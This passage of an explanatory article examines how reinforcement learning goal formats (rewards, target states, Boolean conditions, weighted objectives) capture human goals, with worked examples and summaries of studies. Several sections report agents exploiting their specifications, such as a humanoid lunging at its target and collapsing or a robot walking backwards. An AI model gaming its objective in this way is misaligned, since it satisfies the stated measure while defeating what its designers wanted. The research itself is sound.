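# How well reinforcement learning goal formats express human goals

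## Goals in psychology and in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, a number that scores the step it just took. Someone has to decide beforehand what earns reward, which requires expressing a human goal in a formal way. A goal format is a formal way of telling the agent what to pursue, such as a state to reach, a yes-or-no condition, a set of weights on several objectives, or a full reward function. How much of a human goal can be expressed depends on the format, and researchers have studied this question with both proofs and experiments.

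### The standard model of a task

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, an MDP for a robot arm that can move a block from a table to a drawer might have three states: the block is on the table, in the gripper, or in the drawer, which ends the run. The actions are grasp, release over the drawer, and wait. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. In this example, grasping works 80 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the block on the table, while releasing always works. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step from state s, by action a, to the next state s′. Here it is 1 for the step that puts the block in the drawer and 0 for every other step.

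A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Grasp when the block is on the table, release when the gripper holds it" is a policy. Each run of it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions: table, grasp, held, release, drawer, if the first grasp works. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Researchers often discount it, multiplying each reward by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

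return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the trajectory above earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. One failed grasp delays the reward by a step and lowers the return to 0.81. The expected return V over all possible trajectories satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V), so V is about 0.88. A policy that flips a coin at every step between grasping and waiting has an expected return of about 0.78. With γ = 1, both policies score exactly 1, because both eventually get the block into the drawer. So the discount factor already expresses a small part of what someone wants, in this case that the block gets there sooner.

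In a Markov model, the chance that the next grasp works depends only on the present state and action, not on how many times the gripper has already failed. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current step. The robot's owner therefore can't use one to reward only success on the first grasp, because "the gripper holds the block" is the same state after one attempt as after ten. The owner could add a count of attempts to the state. This is a legitimate fix, but expressing the goal then depends on how someone designs the states, not on the reward alone.

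### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis is the boldest claim about how much one number per step can express. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* credit it to the computer scientists Richard Sutton (2004) and Michael Littman (2017). In Sutton's wording, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...".

The reward hypothesis is loosely worded, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) interprets it phrase by phrase. The paper reads "goals and purposes" as a preference ordering, which ranks any two probability distributions over histories or counts them equal. A history is everything the agent has observed and done. The paper takes "well thought of" to mean that, for every such ordering, some reward function and some way of discounting must rank all policies exactly as the goal does. "Scalar" means that the reward is a single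 number, however many things the person cares about. "Received" leaves open whether the agent computes the reward from its own observations or a designer with a goal in mind supplies it from outside.

On this reading, the hypothesis is that for every goal, some reward function ranks behaviour as the goal does. The function need not be short, and nobody need know how to find it. A single good counterexample would refute the hypothesis, and researchers have proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks.

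Bowling and colleagues pair the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the hypothesis among the three dogmas. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, consider it central to the field's theory and applications, but doubt that it suits biological learning, much of which seems to run on inner drives that are hard to write as an external reward.

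### What psychologists mean by a goal

Psychologists start from creatures that already have goals. In 2008 Elliot and Fryer complained that their colleagues used the word "goal" everywhere but rarely defined it. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) quotes the definition they drew from the literature, that a goal is a "cognitive representation of a future object" that an organism "is committed to approach or avoid". This excludes reflexes, which don't represent the future, and daydreams, which involve no commitment. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for Exercise and Sports Science Australia, likewise counts a wanted outcome as a goal only once the person is willing to put feeling, thought and action into reaching it.

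Ramnerö and Törneke write as behaviour analysts, and they are uneasy with defining a goal as a representation of the future, because the future has no features yet to represent. They recall B. F. Skinner's example of a man who says he is looking for his glasses. Skinner took the statement as shorthand for saying that the man has lost his glasses and will stop what he is doing when he finds them. That translation is close to a goal format in reinforcement learning, since it replaces the mental picture with a test that ends the behaviour. Reinforcement learning does not have to settle whether goals are representations, because a reward function ranks behaviour whether or not the agent contains any picture of the future.

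Elliot and Fryer's definition includes one of the main distinctions between goals, approach versus avoidance. *Hierarchical Brain Networks Active in Approach and Avoidance Goal Pursuit* illustrates it with two people who both strive for an A on a test, one looking forward to the accomplishment and the other trying to escape anything lower. Ramnerö and Törneke report that candidates for psychotherapy lean more towards avoidance goals than other people do, and that this tendency is associated with more severe problems. For a goal format, the distinction matters only if it changes which behaviour is better. Two students have the same goal as far as a reward function is concerned if they rank all possible marks and risks alike.

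Some goals also involve maintaining something rather than attaining it. A definition quoted in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* ranges from biological set points, such as body temperature, to outcomes that take a lifetime. The Australian statement covers a similar range with overcoming an injury, completing a marathon and visiting a gym regularly. A marathon ends, but the body must regulate its temperature for as long as it lives. Gollwitzer (2018), in *The Goal Concept*, adds identity goals, such as being a great father, scientist or piano player. No single act attains these goals and nobody ever attains them fully, but people can feel that they have. In an experiment Gollwitzer describes, people who wanted to be "green" were praised or criticized for the green products they had bought, or got no feedback. Those who were praised later recycled less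 than those who were criticized, and those who got no feedback fell in between. Gollwitzer attributes this to a sense of completion produced by praise, which is a problem when the goal requires sustained action.

The third distinction, between task goals and learning goals, comes from research on learning in people and machines. *Goal-Driven Learning* (Ram and Leake, 1995) illustrates it with a first-time stereo buyer who has $500 and knows nothing about stereos. The buyer's task goal is to get a good buy. The buyer can't choose a shop or a model, so two learning goals arise, to find out where to buy and to find out how to judge competing equipment. The buyer can pursue either one by asking friends, reading magazines or even taking a stereo apart. Some learning goals require only a better arrangement of what the learner already knows. Success at any learning goal depends on what the learner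 knows, not on a change in the shop.

*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews evidence that in people the goal shapes the states, whereas an MDP fixes the states before the goal. Two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other trying to win a slalom race, notice different things, consider different moves and find different outcomes rewarding. In one brain-imaging study, people thought about using objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire, and their cortical responses depended more on an object's usefulness for the current goal than on its identity. Amir and colleagues build a theory on the same idea. For someone who only wants to get to the park, all routes there are equivalent, but if they also want coffee on the way, it matters which routes pass the café. A state description made for the first goal may not include coffee. Any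 goal format that refers to states therefore depends on the choices of whoever defined them.

### Four formats, and what they left out

These distinctions sort goals by motive, duration and subject matter, but a designer of goal formats needs to know what observations would show whether someone has met a goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020, published in a journal in 2022), is the best-known attempt to sort goals by how one could tell they have been met. Autotelic agents set their own goals, so the survey had to define what a goal is.

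Colas and colleagues begin with Elliot and Fryer's definition and turn it into a pair, g = (z, R). The encoding z is a compact description of the goal, which the policy takes as an input alongside the current state. The achievement function R measures progress towards the goal. One agent can then pursue many goals by switching encodings. In the literature they found four formats:

| Format | Encoding | Achievement function | Example |
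|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among objectives | a marker for one of N objectives | the reward function that belongs to the chosen objective | reach a key, or reach a guitar |
| Target features of the state | a point to reach, or an encoded image | minus the distance to the target; or 1 within a set distance and 0 beyond it | bring a block to given coordinates |
| Yes-or-no problem | any statement of a constraint, often an English sentence | 1 if the constraint holds, 0 if not | sort objects by size |
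| Weighted balance | weights β₁ … β_N | β₁R₁ + … + β_N R_N | mix a game's own reward with a bonus for exploring |

The literature used the four goal formats very unevenly. Of the 27 systems that Colas and colleagues classify in their closing table, 20 pursue target features, three pursue yes-or-no problems, two pursue a weighted balance, and two choose from a set of skills. The boundaries between the formats aren't perfectly clear either. One sentence that serves as a yes-or-no goal is an instruction to open a yellow door after a purple one. If both doors stay open, the final scene doesn't show which was opened first. Yet Colas and colleagues state that every approach they reviewed uses goals whose completion one can assess from any single state.

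Colas and colleagues believed that their four formats covered only a small fraction of the goals people pursue. Among the missing types they named were time-extended goals, which can be judged only by watching a sequence of states. Their examples were "jump twice" and fetching the red ball that was left of the sofa yesterday. They traced the gap to the Markov requirement. Designers could get around it by adding a feature to the state, such as the difference between the present state and the first one, but Colas and colleagues considered this ad hoc. They would have preferred reward functions with memory, which very few researchers had built by then, although many had built policies with memory.

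Learning goals, in Ram and Leake's sense, were missing too, though some agents did similar things. Some practised wherever they were improving fastest, and others had to explore a simulated house to answer a question about it. Colas and colleagues had in mind an agent that decides to learn about knitting so that it can knit a friend a birthday pullover. The other gap was optimisation under chosen constraints, such as maximising walking speed while keeping power consumption below a threshold or using only half of the motors. They knew of one partial precedent, their own work on simulated epidemics, in which an agent weighed economic against health costs within limits. That work handled only one kind of limit, and every added constraint required training another value estimate.

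Both the vocabulary and the dissatisfaction have lasted since the early 2020s. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) still describes its field as learning one policy to reach diverse target states. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected games that people had invented for themselves and judged that models were still far from capturing the richness of everyday goals.

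### Eight goals and three questions

Eight everyday goals challenge different parts of these formats. The drawer, jumps, walk and knitting goals are adapted from examples by Colas and colleagues.

1. Put the block in the drawer. How it gets there doesn't matter.
2. Jump twice. There has to be a landing in between.
3. Water the plants every day, with no end date. A missed day is a failure, and no day completes the job.
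4. Walk as fast as possible on a fixed power budget. The budget covers the whole walk, so a sprint at the start leaves less for the rest. (A cap on power at every moment, which is how one might read the survey's version, would be a different goal.)
5. Find a job that is both interesting and well paid. A fortune for tedious work won't do, and neither will fascinating work at starvation wages.
6. Keep the chance of ruin below one percent. A gambler who ends the year rich may still have broken this rule.
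7. Learn enough about knitting to make a pullover. The learner can succeed before any pullover exists.
8. Do well in school. Parent, teacher and pupil may each mean something different by it.

Three questions apply to each of these goals and each format: whether the format can state the goal, whether an agent can learn to achieve the goal from that statement, and whether a person can write the statement down. Discussions of reward tend to conflate these questions. The slides *On Tasks and Rewards* separate some of them. They cover first whether a suitable reward function exists for a given task and environment, then whether an algorithm can find it, and they deliberately leave out how learning unfolds.

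The block example shows why the separation is useful. Suppose the designer encodes the goal as a target position inside the drawer. A reward of 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere expresses the goal plainly, but an untrained arm may move at random for days without ever earning it, which leaves the arm nothing to learn from. A reward equal to minus the distance to the target gives guidance at every step, but it also gives a high score to an arm that presses the block against the outside of a closed drawer. This second reward is easier to learn from but expresses the goal less well. Other techniques affect only learning. Hindsight relabelling, for example, treats a run that missed its target as a successful run towards wherever the block ended up. The agent learns faster from the same number of runs, and the achievement function doesn't change.

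Writing a goal down is a separate difficulty. *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Gureckis, 2024) argues that reducing all goals to reward is insufficient, partly by considering the people who have to specify goals to machines. A proof that a suitable reward function exists does little to help a person who would have to fill in a number for each of a million possible steps. An English sentence is far easier to write, but someone then has to build or train a classifier to detect whether it has come true.

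## Target states and conditions on a single state

A target such as "the block is at these coordinates" is one of the simplest goals to give a learning agent, and the most common in the research. Agents usually pursue it through goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which a single policy, π(a | s, g), chooses the action a from the state s and the goal g. A robot arm trained once can then carry the block to the drawer or to the shelf, depending on the coordinates it receives. Colas and colleagues trace the idea to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work. Early systems learned a separate policy for each goal and shared experience between them. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues showed that one neural network could cover many goals and generalise to new ones.

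### Scoring closeness to a target

A target usually fixes only part of the state. A function φ picks out that part, for example by reducing a full description of arm, block and room to the block's three coordinates. The two usual rewards can then be written as:

distance reward: r = −α‖φ(s′) − g‖

threshold reward: r = 0 if ‖φ(s′) − g‖ ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise

Here s′ is the state after the step, the double bars denote distance, α is a positive scaling factor and ε is the tolerance. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, describes the threshold version as typical. In that version, the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step that ends outside the tolerance, so the best policy is the one that reaches the target soonest.

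The distance reward can mislead when it measures distance in space, as it did with the closed drawer. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) measures distance in time instead. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and nothing afterward. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the best achievable return is γ^d, where d is the number of steps on the shortest path. With γ = 0.9, a target three steps away is worth 0.729.

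Park and colleagues also point out that a complete observation is often a poor description of a goal, because it includes things the agent can't control. For example, an agent that took a photograph of a tidy kitchen literally as its target would have to match the light in the window. They instead describe a target by the time needed to reach it from each other state. They prove that this description keeps enough information for an optimal policy and, under some assumptions about the noise, is the same for any two observations of the same underlying situation.

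### One failed run

As an example of hindsight relabelling, suppose a robot arm has to push a block along a ruler from 0 cm to a target at 30 cm, with a tolerance of 2 cm. An untrained policy makes four pushes, and the block never gets past 18 cm.

| Push | Block afterwards | Reward, target 30 cm | Reward, target changed to 18 cm | Reward, target changed to 11 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cm | −1 | −1 | −1 |
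| 2 | 11 cm | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 cm | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 cm | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With the original target, all four pushes score the same, so the agent can't learn which ones were useful. Relabelling replaces the target with a position the block reached later in the same run and recomputes the rewards. The fourth push then counts as a success for a target of 18 cm, and the second for a target of 11 cm. Because the policy takes the target as an input, what it learns about reaching 11 and 18 cm can help it reach 30 cm.

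Hindsight experience replay, the best-known version, feeds these relabelled steps to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Goal-conditioned supervised learning drops the rewards and trains the policy to copy the pushes, as if an expert had made them to reach 18 cm. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, object that copying ignores the fact that these pushes failed to reach 30 cm. An agent can then keep reinforcing a bad habit, since every outcome counts as a success at something. Their method uses each run as a good example of how to reach the place where it ended. If a learned measure of similarity puts that place far from the original target, the method also uses the run as evidence against taking the same actions for the original target.

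Relabelling also needs runs in which the arm moves the block. If the arm never touches the block, relabelling can only teach it to leave the block where it started. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem on a hard pushing task, where random exploration rarely produced the first contact.

### Where the method stands

Recent work has made agents much better at reaching distant targets. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues enlarged a standard maze for a simulated four-legged robot to four times its usual dimensions. Their agent reached its target in over 80 percent of runs, compared with less than 30 percent for an agent trained with the leading earlier method, but the goal was still a position.

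That is typical of work from 2025 and 2026. Zhang and colleagues represent goals as desired states or observations, note that most of the literature does the same, and exclude abstract goals unless they can be translated into something observable. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) likewise says the goal space is typically a subset of the state space, with natural language as an alternative. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) is more critical and places most benchmarks in a "constrained corner of the design space". In the popular Ant Maze benchmark, for instance, a goal is just the x and y coordinates of the robot's body. "Wash up the dishes" doesn't fit this format, because many different kitchens satisfy it and one kitchen may satisfy several goals at once. The paper adapts the video game Craftax to offer 512 goals, and a simpler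 version to offer 136.

### What AND, OR and NOT add

A yes-or-no condition on a single state describes a set of states, whereas a target specifies one point and its surroundings. The virtual world XLand, introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), was an ambitious use of such conditions. Colas and colleagues describe its goals as Boolean formulas, which join simple statements with AND, OR and NOT. The statements are about being near, being on, seeing or holding something, and they apply to objects, players and floors. For example, a designer could ask an agent to be near a ball and not hold it, in a world that a program had just generated.

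Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what it means to apply AND, OR and NOT to tasks. Their theory makes several assumptions:

- All tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, and every action has a certain outcome.
- Every run ends in one of a shared set of final states.
- The rewards before the end are the same in every task, so tasks differ only in which final states they favour.
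- The reward at the end takes one of two values, high or low.

For final states, the three operations are then short formulas:

A AND B: the smaller of r_A and r_B

A OR B: the larger of r_A and r_B

NOT A: r_high + r_low − r_A

Their main illustration is a grid of four rooms. One task is to end in either top room, and another is to end in either left room. Let the high reward be 1 and the low reward 0. The top right room scores 1 on "top" and 0 on "left", so "top AND left" correctly gives it 0. Earlier researchers had approximated AND by averaging the two rewards, which would give the agent 0.5 for a room that meets only one condition.

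An agent that has learned "top" and "left" separately may still be unable to do "top AND left", even though the combined goal is easy to state. Ordinary training stores the value of each position for reaching the nearest acceptable room. If the nearest top room is the right-hand one, these values don't show the way to the top-left one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train the agent to learn a separate value for every final state, with a severe penalty for ending anywhere else. They prove that applying the same three formulas to these values gives the optimal values for the combined task, with no further training. In a video game with objects of three colours and two shapes, an agent trained only to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

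Two base tasks are enough for 16 combinations in the four rooms, and K base tasks allow up to 2^(2^K). An agent that had learned each of the four rooms as a separate target could reach 15 of the combinations with OR alone, and the sixteenth is the empty task, which favours no room. AND and NOT therefore add no new achievable goals here, but they reduce training, since the agent needs to practise only two tasks instead of four. In a larger version with 40 final positions, seven tasks were enough instead of 40. The operations also help people, because "blue and square" is shorter than a list of every acceptable object. For continuous positions, the operations do widen what a single target can state, since no single point with a tolerance around it covers "anywhere except the doorway".

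*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the guarantees apply to reaching a state in a world without chance, and that the algebra was built for shortest-path problems. In extra experiments by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the combined policies stayed optimal or nearly so when actions had random outcomes or rewards were less sparse. The restriction to final states has more effect on what a formula means. Under "NOT left", the agent must end the run outside the left rooms but may walk through them on the way. A person who says "not through the nursery" usually means that the agent should never enter the nursery. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) keeps the same framework, with fixed rewards before the end and two possible rewards at the end.

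### The drawer and the two jumps

A test on the last state can capture everything a person wants from "put the block in the drawer", because it doesn't matter how the block gets there. The condition "the block is inside the drawer" works slightly better than a target point in the middle of the drawer, since a small tolerance around the point excludes the corners and a large one may include the space under the drawer. Someone who also wants the drawer shut and the gripper empty can add "AND the drawer is closed AND NOT the gripper holds the block".

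No condition on a single state can express "jump twice". A robot that jumps on the spot is in the same pose before the first jump, between the jumps and after the second, so any condition that accepts the final state also accepts the first, and the robot would succeed without jumping. Writing "jump AND jump" doesn't help, because in Boolean algebra A AND A is the same as A. A condition can check that two different events happened if both leave traces, as opening the purple and yellow doors does when they stay open, but it can't check their order.

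The usual fix, as with the count of grasp attempts, is to record some of the past in the state. A designer could add a counter that goes up by one at each landing and then use the condition "the counter equals 2". Hindsight relabelling still works, since a run with one jump becomes a success for "the counter equals 1". But a robot with 1,000 physical states now needs 3,000, which is 1,000 for each count from 0 to 2. If the goal is to visit ten places in any order, the state has to record which ones the robot has visited, which multiplies the number of states by 2^10, or 1,024.

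The designer must also know what to record before the agent starts learning. Colas and colleagues mention one such feature, the difference between the current state and the first one. It is enough for "finish higher than you started", but it can't show whether the agent has jumped twice on the spot, because the difference is zero both before and after the jumps. An agent meant to accept many goals would need every feature that any of those goals might require. Automata that track the stages of a task make this record-keeping more systematic, but they still need some form of memory.

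### Reaching a goal and staying there

The formula for the threshold reward doesn't show whether the run ends when the agent reaches the target region, and this changes the goal even though the test on each state stays the same. If the run continues, each step outside the region still subtracts 1 from the total reward, so the best policy gets there quickly and stays. If the run ends on arrival, only the arrival time counts, so a robot may hit the target at full speed and fall over.

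Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues measured how much reaching a target can differ from staying there. The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent touches the target region at least once, and goal occupancy is the number of steps it spends there, out of 1,000. They trained a simulated humanoid to reach the target as quickly as possible. With a 32-layer network, it had a success rate of 100 percent but negligible occupancy, because it lunged at the target and collapsed. A robot arm trained to push a cube learned to strike it so hard that the cube shot through the target. Its success rate was about 90 percent and its occupancy was near zero. The four-legged robot, which was naturally more stable, overshot slightly, turned back and still spent over 800 steps at the target.

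Their fix is to count the goal as reached only when the agent has been in the region for k steps in a row. With k = 1 this is ordinary arrival. With k = 32 the humanoid learned to slow down as it approached, and occupancy rose to nearly 600. They also proved a lower bound:

expected time at the goal ≥ (1 − p)(H − T)

H is the length of the run, T is the expected time until the k-step condition is first met (counted as H if it never is), and p is the highest chance, at any later step, that the agent is outside the region again. If an agent takes 200 of 1,000 steps on average to meet the condition and p is 0.25, it spends an average of at least 600 steps at the goal. In tests with a robot arm and a humanoid, p was about 1 for both at k = 1. For the arm, it fell to about 0.30 at k = 4, because a cube tends to lie still once it is in place. The humanoid has to keep its balance, and its p was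 still about 0.43 at k = 32.

"Inside the region for 32 steps in a row" is a time-extended goal, since no single state shows how long the agent has been there. Staying as long as possible doesn't require memory of earlier steps, because a reward for each step inside the region expresses that goal. Contrastive reinforcement learning, the earlier method in the comparison, trains agents to spend time at the goal, yet its agents often spent less time there than agents given the k-step condition. So in this case the memory mostly helps with learning.

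In *ChronoSRL*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) directly predict both how long the agent will take to reach the goal and how much time it will spend near it. Without the second prediction, their humanoid spent about 40 percent less time at the goal. They also tried more realistic tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. When the goal was a velocity, two contrastive methods learned to fall in the commanded direction, which briefly produced the right speed but ended the run within about 40 steps. ChronoSRL was the only self-supervised method in the comparison that learned to hold a velocity, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second. A standard algorithm with a hand-designed reward did better, with an error of 0.07.

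An agent that stays at its goal may still get there in a way nobody wanted. The ChronoSRL robot's targets specified a position and a heading but not how to walk, and the robot walked to them backwards unless Bohlinger and Peters added a cost to make it walk forwards. They had to remove that cost for a climbing task because it kept the robot from getting up boxes higher than a few centimetres, and the robot then climbed backwards too.

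### Whether people can write these goals down

Many people assume that targets are easier to specify than rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this in a main study of 30 people, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen wrote specifications and the other 15 predicted behaviour from specifications. Everyone used both targets and rewards, in varying order, in three simple domains: a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks, and a battery-powered self-driving car picking up a passenger. Each domain had six or seven yes-or-no facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one that ended the task.

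The people writing specifications watched a video of the desired behaviour. For a target, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a grid with a score for each pair of fact and action, and the reward for a step was the sum of the scores of all facts true at the time. There were two follow-up studies. One added animations showing which facts became false during the video. The other used only the suitcase domain and asked for scores on facts without actions.

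| Sub-study | People | Answers per format | Correct targets | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, with animations | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, scores on facts alone | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 45 | 93% | 91% |

In the main writing task, people got 21 of 45 rewards right but only 8 of 45 targets. Their most frequent mistake with targets was to include facts that were true only partway through the task. They would list "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, which made the target impossible to achieve. They were describing the course of events, but a target can specify only the outcome. This causes fewer problems in a reward grid, which can give points for something that happens on the way.

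Some of the gap also comes from how Rani and colleagues marked the answers. They compared each target with the correct list, so an incomplete list was wrong. They checked each reward by computing the best behaviour under it, and accepted it even if several behaviours tied for best, which happened in four cases. Without those four, 38 percent of the rewards would have been correct, still about twice the figure for targets.

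The animations brought the scores close together, to 73 and 67 percent, which fits the explanation that people had lost track of which facts were still true. But only five people took part, and the two scores differ by a single answer. The other follow-up is harder to interpret. Rani and colleagues conclude from it that having actions had helped people write rewards. Yet people wrote correct rewards more often without actions (67 percent) than in the main study (47 percent), and the two studies also used different domains.

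Participants found targets less work than rewards. On a scale from 0 to 20, they rated the mental demand of writing a target at 9.4 and of writing a reward at 12.7. Writing a target took 82 seconds on average, and writing a reward took 149. Of the 15 people in the main writing task, 13 found targets easier and 11 found them more intuitive. In the prediction task, the differences in mental demand and time were not statistically significant, but 13 of 15 people again found targets easier. The significance tests treat 45 answers from 15 people as independent observations, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results. However, the time difference recurred in both follow-ups.

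Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary because they cover only small worlds without chance, in which a person can read the complete list of facts. Still, the study undermines the idea that a target is automatically the safer choice for a beginner. People like the format and work faster with it, but they can misunderstand what a target specifies.

### A reward that makes everything optimal

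The same paper includes a proof meant to show that rewards are more expressive than targets. According to its Proposition 1, if a run in a deterministic world never visits the same state twice, some reward function makes that run optimal, even if no target does.

The first half of the proof is sound. Suppose a robot goes from the hall to the kitchen through the garden, although a door connects the two rooms directly. Rani and colleagues define an optimal plan for a target as a shortest one, so no target can make the detour optimal. For the second half, they choose a reward of zero everywhere. Every behaviour then earns the same return, so every behaviour is optimal, including the detour.

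The proposition is true as worded, but the zero reward does not express the detour. It ranks the garden route, the direct route and standing in the hall forever equally. By the paper's definition, this reward is underspecified because other behaviours are also optimal. The proof shows only that a reward can make a run one of the optimal ones, which is a very weak sense of expressing it.

The designer can build a better reward if each pair of state and action can have its own number. Each action on the demonstrated route, including the one that ends the task, gets 0, and every other action gets −1. With a discount factor above zero, any departure from the route lowers the return, so the garden walk is the only optimal run. This argument assumes that no state occurs twice, since a repeated state might require two different actions. Jumping twice on the spot breaks that assumption. The argument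 also does not automatically apply to the reward grids in the study, which can only add up scores for individual facts.

Adding up scores also causes the opposite problem. Proposition 2 turns any correct target into a reward by giving the same positive score to each target fact that is true when the agent ends the task. Suppose there are two target facts worth 1 point each, and the first is already true but the second would take seven more steps. With γ = 0.9, ending the task now earns 1 point, while finishing the job is worth 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96. The agent does better by stopping with one fact still false, because a sum gives credit for partial success, which an AND would not.

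## Weights on several objectives

Credit for partial success is a flaw when someone needs every fact on a list to be true, but it is useful when objectives compete. A driver may accept a slower route to avoid a toll, for instance, if the toll is high enough. The weighted balance, the last of the four common formats, expresses such a trade-off by multiplying each objective's reward by a weight β:

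R(s) = β₁R₁(s) + β₂R₂(s) + … + β_N R_N(s)

With a weight of 1 on one objective and 0 on the others, the agent's goal is that objective alone. Because returns are sums, a policy's expected return under R is the same weighted sum of its expected returns on the separate objectives.

Colas and colleagues illustrate the format with two agents that play Atari video games. One is *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020), which adds a novelty bonus, multiplied by β, to the game's own reward. The bonus is large when the agent sees something unlike anything earlier in the same run, and it slowly shrinks for things the agent has met in many runs. A single neural network learns a policy for each of several values of β. At β = 0, the agent plays only for points. *Never Give Up* was the first agent to score in *Pitfall!* without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features.

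*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) used 32 pairs of a β, the weight on novelty, and a discount factor. Before each game, a selection algorithm picks a pair, favouring those that have recently earned the most points. Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) builds on the same design. Colas and colleagues read β as a goal that the agent sets for itself. The formula supports that reading, but nobody running these agents wants novelty for its own sake. Since each β is selected for the points it earns, it is only a means to a single objective.

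### Three jobs and a coin

Someone looking for a job that is both interesting and well paid wants both things for their own sake. Suppose an agent could follow three policies, each leading to a different job:

| Job | Interest | Pay | Score with weights w and 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fascinating, unpaid | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Tedious, lucrative | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme jobs always scores at least 5. No value of w therefore makes the balanced job the best, even though neither extreme job beats it on both interest and pay. Two negative weights could make it the best, but they would penalize interest and pay, so a job with neither would rank even higher. If the balanced job scored (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would make it the best.

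On a chart of interest against pay, the point (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and no choice of weights can give a point below such a line the highest weighted sum. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes such points as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of policies that nobody can improve on one objective without making them worse on another.

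Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between the two extreme jobs. The average result is (5, 5), which beats the balanced job on both interest and pay. But the person would end up with either a fascinating job with no pay or a well-paid but boring one. Someone who needs some of each would take the balanced job instead.

A utility function u turns scores on several objectives into one number. To reward balance, let u be the lower of the two scores. The order of calculation then matters:

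valuing average outcomes: u(E[G])

valuing each outcome: E[u(G)]

G is the list of returns from one run, and E takes the average over runs. If the person judges the average outcome, the coin is worth 5, because both scores average 5. If the person judges each run's outcome separately, the coin is worth 0, because the lower score is 0 whichever way it lands. The balanced job is worth 4 in both cases.

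According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), researchers in the field most often evaluate average outcomes, while game theorists most often evaluate each outcome separately. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where each approach is suitable. A company that edits many videos a day can judge its system by average speed and power use, while a patient undergoes a treatment once and wants that one outcome to be good.

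### Balance every year, in every career, or on average

Mertens and colleagues add the option of applying u at every step and then summing the results. This suits a car that hits things, because many gentle bumps don't injure a passenger as one hard crash does. The three ways of valuing balance can disagree about the same behaviour, as a two-year career shows:

| Plan | Lower of the average totals | Average of the lower total | Sum of each year's lower score | Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 |
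|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced job both years | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One year in each extreme job | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One coin toss, same job both years | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With a weighted sum, the last column would be the same for all three methods, because it makes no difference whether the designer combines the scores every year, at the end of each career or after averaging over many careers.

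Some problems involve several of these timescales at once. In an example by Mertens and colleagues, three employees spend 30 days sharing three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. Ignoring random variation, the most skilled employee absorbs 17.5 units a day on the worst task. That is below 25, the level around which harm from a day's dose rises steeply. But over 30 days it adds up to 525 units, well above the corresponding monthly level of 400. The next most skilled employee would absorb 28 units a day on the same task, which is above the daily level. Mertens and colleagues found that different ways of applying utility led to different work schedules, and they say existing methods don't optimise for all of these effects together.

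### Which combinations reduce to a single reward

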